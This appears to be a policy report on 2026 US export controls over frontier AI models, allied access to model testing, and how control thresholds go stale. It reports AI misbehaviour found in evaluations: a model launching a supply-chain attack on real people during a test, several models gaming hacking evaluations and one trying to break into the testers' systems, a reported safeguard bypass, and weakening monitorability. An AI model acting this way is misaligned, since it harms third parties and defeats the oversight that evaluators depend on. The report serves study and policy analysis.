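Both arguments can be right about the same model. Finan's distinction between ordinary and highly sensitive goods suggests restricting the dangerous ability, or access by unvetted users, while selling the rest of the model's services freely. The hospital group could then have its records assistant without getting a tool for breaking into networks. This works only if the developer's safeguards can block the second use while allowing the first.

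Governments could check for foreign availability by testing the best open-weight model on the same dangerous tasks as the restricted model, with the same tools and computing budget. If it did as well, the restriction would deny attackers little except convenience and scale. Scale could still matter, since someone who downloads a model needs computers to run it, and the chip controls make those scarcer in China. If the open-weight model did much worse, the members would still have time before open-weight models caught up.

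A head start helps only the defenders who have the model. Allied countries run some software that American companies do not. If Washington withholds a model from allied security agencies as well as from attackers, flaws in that software may remain unfixed when open-weight models catch up.

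## US limits on foreign access to AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred everyone outside the country, including allied security agencies, from using two of the most capable American models. It lifted the ban after 18 days. In September it asked developers not to give British government testers access to new models, but it reportedly dropped that request the next month.

### Eighteen days in June

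Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved for selected organizations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable has extra safeguards to block cyberattacks and other dangerous uses.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government and UK AISI among the testers who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that US officials had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

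On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

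Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department uses such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Lutnick's was the first to cover every foreigner in the world. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

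Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The immediate cause was a way round Fable's safeguards, reportedly found by researchers at Amazon. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, compared the result to a working "cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read and repair some code, and had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

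If Anthropic was right, the order did little to hinder attackers, because they could use GPT-5.5 instead. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Anthropic was preparing to go public and had reason to play down the problem. A bypass tested only on easy flaws might also work on serious ones. Kessler told Congress that the government had made its own assessment, and named CAISI as the body that does such work. Without a published account of the tests, outsiders cannot tell which side was right.

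UK AISI had already tested the safeguards, so it could have given a second opinion. But the order cut off its access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The government was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his case for a permanent review agency does not depend on it. Allied governments could not be sure whether they had lost access to the models because of a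 security problem or because of the government's dispute with Anthropic.

### Trusted partners

At the G7 summit in Evian a few days later, delegates talked to Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners". A diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*).

It matters to allies whether trusted partners are countries or companies. If Britain were a trusted partner, its banks, hospitals and testers could all expect access on known terms, much as experts from Australia Group countries can receive some biological information without an American licence. If the partners were companies, the US government would choose among British customers one by one, and the British government might have no say.

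On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. But the approved partners were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. That month OpenAI also agreed to the government's request to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first, without an export control order.

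Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to cut off access again. Anthropic and the administration also continued Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos for defensive work. Anthropic had earlier said it would extend the programme to 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

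Foreign officials mostly asked for access. A spokesman for the European Commission said it wanted to step up talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos and had an OpenAI model for cybersecurity in the meantime. He added that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to help set the controls so that everyone applied similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". President Trump said the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and Europe was losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs.

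The argument continued, mostly in private, around the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that only a few countries, including Britain, could initially evaluate Mythos. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use any ability available to their adversaries if they moved first, though this would be hard without access to the model.

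The same article reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test, which is the best evidence for the administration's caution. The government has good reason to want some time to fix such vulnerabilities before more people get the model, but its allies also need early access to find and fix their own.

### British testers and Mythos 5.1

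UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 again in July when, during a cyber evaluation, the model attempted a supply-chain attack against real people who had nothing to do with the test (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victims rely on. When the researchers recreated the situation, Mythos often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

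An ally made this important finding about an American model. But a cautious American official could conclude that every extra institute running cyber tests is another place where a dangerous model can get out of control.

By 9 September Anthropic had withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic had announced that only a set of American organizations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to admit more US and foreign partners as quickly as possible.

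Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

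If so, the policy had been looser in June, when UK AISI helped test Fable before its release. The American testers may have gone first then, which would be consistent with what the official said. But when developers release models every few weeks, a rule about who goes first can easily exclude the second tester altogether.

The security argument fits Mythos 5.1 fairly well, because few people had access to it, but it fits the other models less well. Kelly links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. Once customers are using a model, keeping it from British testers does nothing to protect American networks. UK AISI could presumably test the released products as a customer, but it would have lost the chance to report a problem before the launch and might not get a version with reduced safeguards.

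Asked about the request, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The institute's access had always been voluntary, so neither he nor the UK government could require it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a sign that the administration was softening towards international work on AI safety. On 9 October, the president's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain, whose government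 was preparing to press for tougher security and international regulation.

The reversal made British testing possible again but did not give UK AISI a right to test. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users and Mythos 5.2 to organizations that apply and pass its checks, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. It is unclear whether UK AISI tested either model before its release.

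### Is using a model an export?

Suppose a Canadian engineer in Toronto asks Fable to find errors in a program. The model runs on a server in the United States and sends back text. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what counts as the exported item.

If the engineer makes the same request during a visit to San Francisco, nothing crosses a border. But the deemed-export rule that worries biosecurity testers may still apply if Anthropic has released controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. Lutnick's letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners in the United States.

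Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might be controlling. Each would affect different people and raises its own legal difficulty.

| What Anthropic exports | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone who is sent a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who ask for controlled information | The letter did not mention answers or say which controlled items they would help to make |
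| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | The Commerce Department had long advised that remote use of software is not an export |

Weights are the easiest case, because anyone who holds them has the technology itself. But a control on weights would have affected some of Anthropic's own researchers, including people who might have been needed to fix the safeguards, and not the engineer in Toronto.

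Controlling a model's answers would target the danger more directly. US export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for making a cyberweapon might qualify. Most answers would not, so this reasoning supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters are too weak to separate dangerous requests from the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were that weak.

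The Commerce Department appears to have chosen the broadest option. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the meaning of "release" a long way. In 2016 the department said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. Fable users see the model's replies but not its weights, design or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the department concluded in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

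The government's best reply is that enough use of a model can transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the code that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that a programmer wrote.

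That comparison is good but not decisive. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories are copying its models in this way, so the risk is more than theoretical. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so the risk might justify limits on heavy users but hardly a ban on a single engineer who wants help fixing a program.

The letter also cited two powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other concerns military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Britain and Canada are not plausible candidates for that list, so it is hard to see how this power could justify excluding their citizens.

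On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion builds its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers and that a small company could not recover what it lost during a suspension. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which ended the immediate harm but left the legal question unresolved.

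The government did not concede the point. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's final letter, under which a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including deemed exports. Kessler later told Congress that companies that bypassed the government's voluntary testing framework now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

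The critics have the stronger legal arguments, but the government had a practical reason to control use. A foreign attacker needs only a model's answers, so a rule limited to weights would not have addressed the danger officials said they feared.

### AI models on the multilateral lists

The June order rested on American law alone. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has examined how the export control lists that allies have already agreed on might also cover some AI models, as software or as technology.

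Software needs a licence if an entry on the control list describes it, or if its maker specially designed or modified it to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology needs one only if it is "required" for the listed item to reach its controlled performance. A model trained to guide a particular missile would probably meet these tests, but a general-purpose model probably would not, because missile guidance is one of thousands of things it might help with. Training data can be a useful clue, since selecting and labelling data for a weapon shows what engineers want the model to do.

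The Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of technical data includes "models" alongside blueprints and diagrams, but the word may not cover AI models. Mayer Brown points out that the American definition has included it since at least 1996, long before systems like Fable existed.

The control lists generally exempt software and information in the public domain, so they barely apply to published open-weight models. But catch-all controls can apply to an unlisted model, such as one meant for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. These controls depend on how a particular buyer intends to use the model, so they could not justify refusing everyone.

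The existing entry on intrusion software comes closest to the worry about Mythos, since it covers systems for creating such software. It would still be hard to argue that Anthropic had specially designed a model for that purpose when the model also does unrelated work such as drafting contracts. Lutnick's letter did not name any listed item that the models helped to make or use.

SIPRI recommends that states explain how they interpret these tests and consider new control list entries, with technical parameters, for sensitive uses such as facial recognition. Mayer Brown similarly suggests that the US department could publish the abilities that concern it in a temporary category of its control list. Other developers would then know where the limit was. They could not learn this from the June order, which named two products from one company.

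### Possession and use

Seventeen months earlier, in January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's Commerce Department had issued a rule that put model weights on the export control list and capped chip sales to many countries. The rule would still have let the engineer in Toronto use any American model that its developer offered there. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule as too burdensome, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". The administration later imposed much stricter limits, though on only two models.

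China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The draft does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

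| Measure | What it controlled | Foreign use over the internet | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Model weights and chips | Allowed | The next administration moved to rescind it in May 2025 |
| US order, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Needed a licence | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| US request, September 2026 | New OpenAI and Anthropic models | Concerned only UK AISI's testing | Reportedly reversed in October |
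| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Technologies on a list of 23 | Allowed | Still a proposal when published |

The 2025 rule and the Chinese draft both control possession of the technology. This suits a government that mainly fears a rival will copy or alter its best models, and it lets developers keep their foreign customers. It also resembles traditional export control, in which officials decide who may hold an item. Tech Policy Press points out that with a hosted model, "access to capability rather than possession of technology" crosses the border.

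Controlling use is a more direct way to stop foreign hackers, but nationality is a poor way to identify them. The June order would have allowed access to an American criminal while denying it to a Canadian hospital's security team. It also required Anthropic to know every user's citizenship. The company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect this information, so a future order might shut out foreigners without shutting out Americans. That would make such an order much easier for an American government to impose.

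### One government's line around its own citizens

CoCom's members jointly controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. When an American firm wanted to sell Moscow a listed computer, Britain and France had a vote on the sale. The June order restricted access for all non-Americans, which put a British official in the same legal position as a Russian one. Allies did not vote on the order, and there was no agreed list of what it covered.

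The nearest precedent is the Siberian pipeline dispute, in which Washington also applied its controls to allied firms. European governments could defy those controls because the turbines were in European factories. In 2026, however, the models were on Anthropic's computers, and no French or British law could make an American company serve foreign users.

Neither of the 2026 episodes was a defection, because the United States had never promised its allies access to its companies' models. A government that hosts a dangerous technology can reasonably want to examine it first, and CoCom members were also free to keep their own machine tools at home. But the allies did lose access they had come to depend on without an agreement.

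There is also little evidence that allied pressure restored access to the models. The June order cut off American customers too, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, publicly asked the government to lift it. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The September request harmed American companies much less, so commercial pressure is a weaker explanation for its reversal. British diplomacy may have helped, but the administration did not publicly explain why it changed its mind.

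The allies' remaining option is to depend less on American models. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American technology where they could and to "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit from that. Building without American technology is also far harder for a frontier model than it was for a machine part. But allied governments could reduce the risk without matching the best American model. For many purposes, they could keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve.

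## Keeping controls and tests up to date

If governments wrote AI abilities into their control lists, as SIPRI has suggested, they would have to keep revising the entries. A rule can go out of date because it covers things that no longer matter, misses things that now do, or uses a measure that no longer reflects the danger.

| What goes wrong | Export control case | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers something that no longer matters | CoCom restricted personal computers that shops sold all over the world | A restriction on an ability that open-weight models already have |
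| The rule misses something that now matters | American chip controls left out high-bandwidth memory until December 2024 | The Network's 2026 guidance on automated tests leaves out agents |
| The measure stops tracking the danger | Chip firms found ways round the first American performance limits | A model gets credit for hacking tasks on which it cheated |

Lind and Mastanduno report that the Biden administration's first chip controls focused on processors, so Chinese firms could keep importing large quantities of the fast memory that advanced AI systems also need. They also report that the administration reset its performance thresholds in October 2023 because industry had found ways around the earlier ones.

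Officials can fix these problems by deleting an entry, adding one or changing the measure. Governments have found adding much easier than deleting.

### Why control lists grew

Lind and Mastanduno attribute the growth of CoCom's controls partly to the military use of civilian technology. The Soviet armed forces drew on the civilian economy, so an official who looked hard enough could find a military use for almost any advanced product. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States urged its partners to tighten restrictions on personal computers, even those with common commercial uses.

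Foreign policy crises had a similar effect. Soviet units drove into Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western firms had helped to equip. American officials had considered the equipment harmless, but the use of the trucks made it a political issue. In 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon flew over the United States, the US government added six Chinese aerospace firms to its list of restricted buyers.

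Fear of blame also kept items on the list. Members of Congress who distrusted détente publicized cases like the trucks, and licensing officials adopted a "better safe than sorry" approach. An official who dropped a control might have to explain why the product had turned up in a Soviet weapon, but was unlikely to be blamed for a sale that never happened. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on keeping the controls on personal computers, although *The Economist* pointed out in 1984 that anybody could buy one "at a thousand different places". By then the controls did more to burden Western manufacturers than to keep computers from the Soviet Union.

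The Biden administration promised a "small yard" of controlled technologies with a "high fence" around it. A former official told Lind and Mastanduno about fighting "a battle to restrict the size of the yard" every day. In October 2023 the administration extended its chip licensing requirements to 43 more countries and added several dozen technologies and materials to its controls. In December 2024 it added another 24 types of chipmaking equipment.

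Some of this growth was justified. Many of the 43 countries had shown a suspicious rise in chip imports, and the controls on memory closed a gap. But with each addition, officials have more licence applications to judge and allies stand to lose more trade, so the list becomes harder to enforce if nothing is ever removed.

The same pressures would apply to AI. Almost any general-purpose model has some military use. A serious cyberattack would bring calls for stricter limits, and an official who had cleared the model used in it would be easy to blame.

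### How CoCom cut its list

The United States resisted its allies' requests for a shorter list until 1990. Lewis, writing in June of that year, gives several reasons for the change. Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and the United States wanted their successors to have working industries and telephone systems. By February, members had to compromise to keep CoCom effective. The Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that usually resisted cuts, had lost influence. American companies were also pressing for change, and the Bush administration accepted some of the advice of an industry committee that wanted to free more telecommunications equipment, computers and machine tools from controls.

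At a meeting in Paris on 6 and 7 June, the United States showed it was willing to shorten the list. Members deleted 30 items, effective 1 July, and considered eight more for August. Lewis thought these cuts were extremely important in keeping CoCom from collapsing. In 1991 members replaced what remained of the industrial list with a shorter "core list".

Washington had also proposed letting East European countries buy more advanced technology than the Soviet Union could, if they agreed to stop it from being re-exported there. This let the Americans relax controls without deciding that a product was harmless whoever bought it, though most other members disliked distinguishing between neighbouring countries.

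When every member must agree to changes, replacing a list can be easier than removing old entries from it, because a single government can block a deletion. If members start again from an empty list, an item is left off unless they all agree to add it.

But it took the collapse of the Soviet bloc to get CoCom's members to this point, and governments that restrict AI models cannot count on a comparable event. Smaller cuts are possible in ordinary times. In December 2025, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement removed entries on certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer thought had any military significance, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

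### Russia's veto

Adding items to Wassenaar's list has become harder. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, a law firm's briefing, says Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Commission (2025) also blamed Russia's behaviour for the difficulty of reaching agreement. The members negotiate in private, so outsiders cannot count the proposals that Russia blocked or check its reasons. The pandemic had already disrupted the work. The members' plenary meeting in late 2022 was their first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

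Wassenaar's members can still agree on some updates. In 2025 they agreed to change entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes. They struggle mainly with new technologies. The chair's account of that year's changes does not mention quantum computers or advanced chips, which several Western governments most wanted to control.

Those governments adopted matching controls outside Wassenaar. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden wrote national lists for some emerging technologies. The EU then looked for a legal way to put such items on its common list. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* explains that the Commission may amend the list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. It was therefore unclear whether an item that Russia had blocked qualified.

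The member states got around this by telling the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission could then add items on which Wassenaar as a whole had not agreed. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reports that the new EU rules took effect on 15 November 2025 and that similar British entries were due on 16 December. The EU's 2026 update also included commitments that went beyond Wassenaar's decisions, according to The Brussels Times.

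Russia's veto therefore delayed these controls but did not prevent them. They reached the EU's common list more than three and a half years after the invasion.

### What the willing states lost

All 42 Wassenaar members, including India, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye, make a political commitment to control the items on its list. The EU and British entries do not commit those four countries, so a buyer may be able to get the same item there without a licence. This matters little if only the states willing to control an item can make it, but more as other countries learn to produce it.

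Separate national lists are also harder to match, and Hogan Lovells warns that they may differ in language, legal form and coverage. If France defined a quantum computer by its size and Italy by its error rate, the same machine might need a licence in France but not in Italy. A firm with factories in both countries could then export from Italy.

EU law offers a partial remedy. A member state can require licences for items on another member's national list, and the Commission published a compilation of these lists in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). But members don't have to use this power, so EU-wide entries, which apply in all 27 countries, solve more of the problem.

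The willing states probably lose some information too. Wassenaar's members report refused exports of items on the common list. If France refuses to sell a quantum computer that is not on that list, it has no similar duty to tell South Korea or Japan. The states that went outside the common list to move faster would need to set up their own way to share refusals.

### How quickly a threshold can become useless

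Even without a veto, Wassenaar's process is slow for AI, because each government still has to write a new entry into its own rules.

The United States took more than 14 months to finish adopting the Wassenaar Arrangement's December 2021 decisions, although it had added four technologies sooner (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions*, 2023). It published its rule on the 2022 decisions after about ten and a half months (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions*, 2023). The EU published its version of the December 2025 decisions on 19 November 2026 (AEB, *Check your material master*, 2026).

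UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, performance would grow about 2.7-fold in the eleven and a half months between Wassenaar's 2025 meeting and the EU's publication. A proposal that just missed the meeting would wait another year, and performance would have grown nearly eightfold by the time the proposal reached EU law.

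Progress on a single test can be even faster. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. People could solve all of them, but frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

If governments had agreed in March to consult one another about any model that scored above 50 per cent, the threshold would have seemed remote. Eight months later, both GPT-6.2 Astra (70.3 per cent) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (79 per cent) were above it, even on the standard setup. A threshold no longer helps officials decide which models need attention once every leading model passes it.

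These scores show that a threshold can go from apparently unreachable to nearly useless before it can be revised at an annual meeting. They do not show that the models became more dangerous by the same amount, because ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous abilities. The setup also changed the ranking, a more extreme case of the differences in test conditions that the Network found in its joint exercises.

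### When models cheat

A test can also lose its value without becoming too easy. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined what models did when trying to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Each task had rules about what the model could attack. The institute counted a model as cheating if it broke those rules or went outside the task to find a shortcut.

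All five models it tested tried to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. One test was impossible to solve because the testers had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt did no damage, but it set off a security alert.

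UK AISI used another AI model to look for cheating, which may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. The institute thinks training methods account for much of the difference between models, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating. But developers have known about the problem for more than a year and have not eliminated it.

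These are rates of attempted cheating, and an attempt does not necessarily produce a false score. UK AISI's staff read the transcripts before publishing results, and they believe that no undetected cheating has inflated their published scores. But according to the institute, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

An example shows how this would affect a threshold of 50 per cent that governments had agreed a year earlier. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and cheats on 12 of them, a rate within the range that UK AISI found. It solves 46 of the other 88 tasks honestly and gets the right answer on six of the 12 where it cheated.

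| How testers treat the 12 tasks | Score | Above 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Count every correct answer | 52 out of 100 | Yes |
| Count cheating as failure | 46 out of 100 | No |
| Leave those tasks out | 46 out of 88, or 52.3% | Yes |

Both methods are defensible, but either can be inaccurate. Counting every answer gives the model credit for abilities it may lack, while counting cheating as failure treats it as unable to do tasks it might have solved honestly. If an agreement did not mention cheating, each government could choose the method that gave the verdict it wanted.

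Some cheating is also evidence of danger. A model that breaks into the testing system has shown a hacking ability, even if it has not shown the ability the task was meant to measure. Testers should report such attempts separately, because a single score would hide them.

### When monitoring gets harder

Developers can also limit harm by using a monitor, often a second AI model, that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and can stop the agent before it does damage. In May 2026 UK AISI warned that this kind of oversight was likely to weaken. By December its tests of unreleased models showed this happening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties monitors depend on were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

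If safeguards become less effective, a threshold can become too lenient even if the model's score stays the same. Suppose governments agreed that developers could release models with a certain hacking score because monitors caught 95 per cent of their harmful actions. If monitors later caught only 90 per cent, twice as many harmful actions would get through. The governments would need to retest the safeguards as well as the models.

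Weaker monitoring also makes the scores less reliable, because testers use monitors to find cheating. Asking the models is not a good substitute. When UK AISI asked them about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and many had written nothing about it in their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that investigators need the same kind of evidence to work out what happened after an incident.

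### Four ways to keep up

Governments could give rules an expiry date, let a technical group update them, allow members to act alone for a time, or rely on catch-all clauses.

| Remedy | Speed | Consent that governments give up |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Takes effect on a date fixed in advance | No member can keep an old control in place by blocking its removal |
| Technical group with delegated authority | Weeks or months | Governments can object to changes but no longer approve each one |
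| Interim national control | Hours to months | The state that acts gives up nothing, but its partners have no say |
| Catch-all clause | Already in force when the problem appears | Governments consent once to a broad rule, and officials apply it case by case |

An expiry date removes outdated rules only if they are allowed to lapse. The American export control law of 1979 expired in 2001, but presidents kept its controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a new law in 2018. Casey notes that the 2018 law has no expiry date.

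The EU has a weaker kind of expiry. In 2021 it gave the Commission power to amend the dual-use list for five years, a period that could be tacitly extended. The Commission had to report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ended, by 9 December 2025. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, more than seven months after that deadline. It is two pages long and finds a "clear need" for another five years. A deadline does little to ensure a serious review if everyone expects renewal.

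Expiry dates are also dangerous in a group that includes a hostile member. If the entries on Wassenaar's control lists had needed unanimous renewal after 2022, Russia could have ended them one by one. Expiry dates suit a smaller group whose members trust one another to renew what they still need.

The EU's system is also the best example here of delegated authority. In just over four years, the Commission used it to adopt seven acts, six of which updated the control list. The Commission must consult experts from every member state, and the Council and the European Parliament have two months to object. It adopted the 2025 list on 8 September, and the list was published on 14 November, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). That is much faster than the four years Wassenaar's members took to amend their entry on intrusion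 software, but the Commission could move quickly because the member states had already agreed on what to control.

For AI tests, a technical group could replace tasks that have become too easy, raise computing budgets and decide how to score cheating, while governments kept control of the threshold. Governments would still give up more control than it seems, since changing the number of attempts can be enough to move a model across that threshold. A short period for objections, like the EU's, would let them block a change with large political consequences.

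Interim national controls are the fastest way to fill a gap. The US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order on Fable and Mythos. The Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment took longer, but the Netherlands did not have to wait for Wassenaar members to agree. However, partners may disagree with an interim measure or learn of it too late to prepare. Having the controls expire automatically after, say, six months would limit the harm to partners and give the government that imposed them a reason to persuade the others.

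A catch-all clause needs no update when a new technology appears, because it applies based on an item's likely use. EU law has one for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that buyers may use for repression, and SIPRI reports that exporters must tell the authorities if their own checks reveal such a risk. But it is hard to know what the clause requires. The EU adopted it in May 2021 but did not publish draft guidelines for exporters until March 2023.

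An AI version could require members to tell one another about any seriously dangerous ability their testers find, even if no agreed test covers it. This duty would have covered agents before the Network had written any guidance on testing them. Such broad wording would be a poor basis for restricting a model, because a developer could not know in advance where the limit was, as Anthropic found in June. Governments could accept vaguer wording in a duty to report than in a rule that takes a product off the market, because officials who interpret a reporting duty too broadly do much less harm.

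## Designs for an evaluation coalition

One of the least demanding promises governments could make is to report dangerous abilities to one another. They could also agree to rely on each other's tests, to consult before a developer releases a model, or to decide together which models to restrict. People who call for "international coordination" on AI testing often don't specify which of these they mean, although the burdens on members differ greatly.

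### Four promises

| Design | What members promise | What they give up | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of findings | To tell one another what their tests show | Some secrecy, including some of their developers' secrets | Denial notifications |
| Mutual recognition | To accept another member's test or certificate in place of their own | The right to insist on a test of their own | None in export control, but aviation regulators do it |
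| Consultation before release | To hear a partner's objection before a release goes ahead | Time, and the option of acting without explanation | The no-undercut rule |
| Joint decision | To restrict or allow a model only as the group decides | The final say over their own developers | CoCom's exceptions procedure |

Under mutual recognition, governments accept each other's evaluation evidence, but each still decides what to do about a model. A government that has consulted its partners can also ignore their advice, which it could not do under a joint decision.

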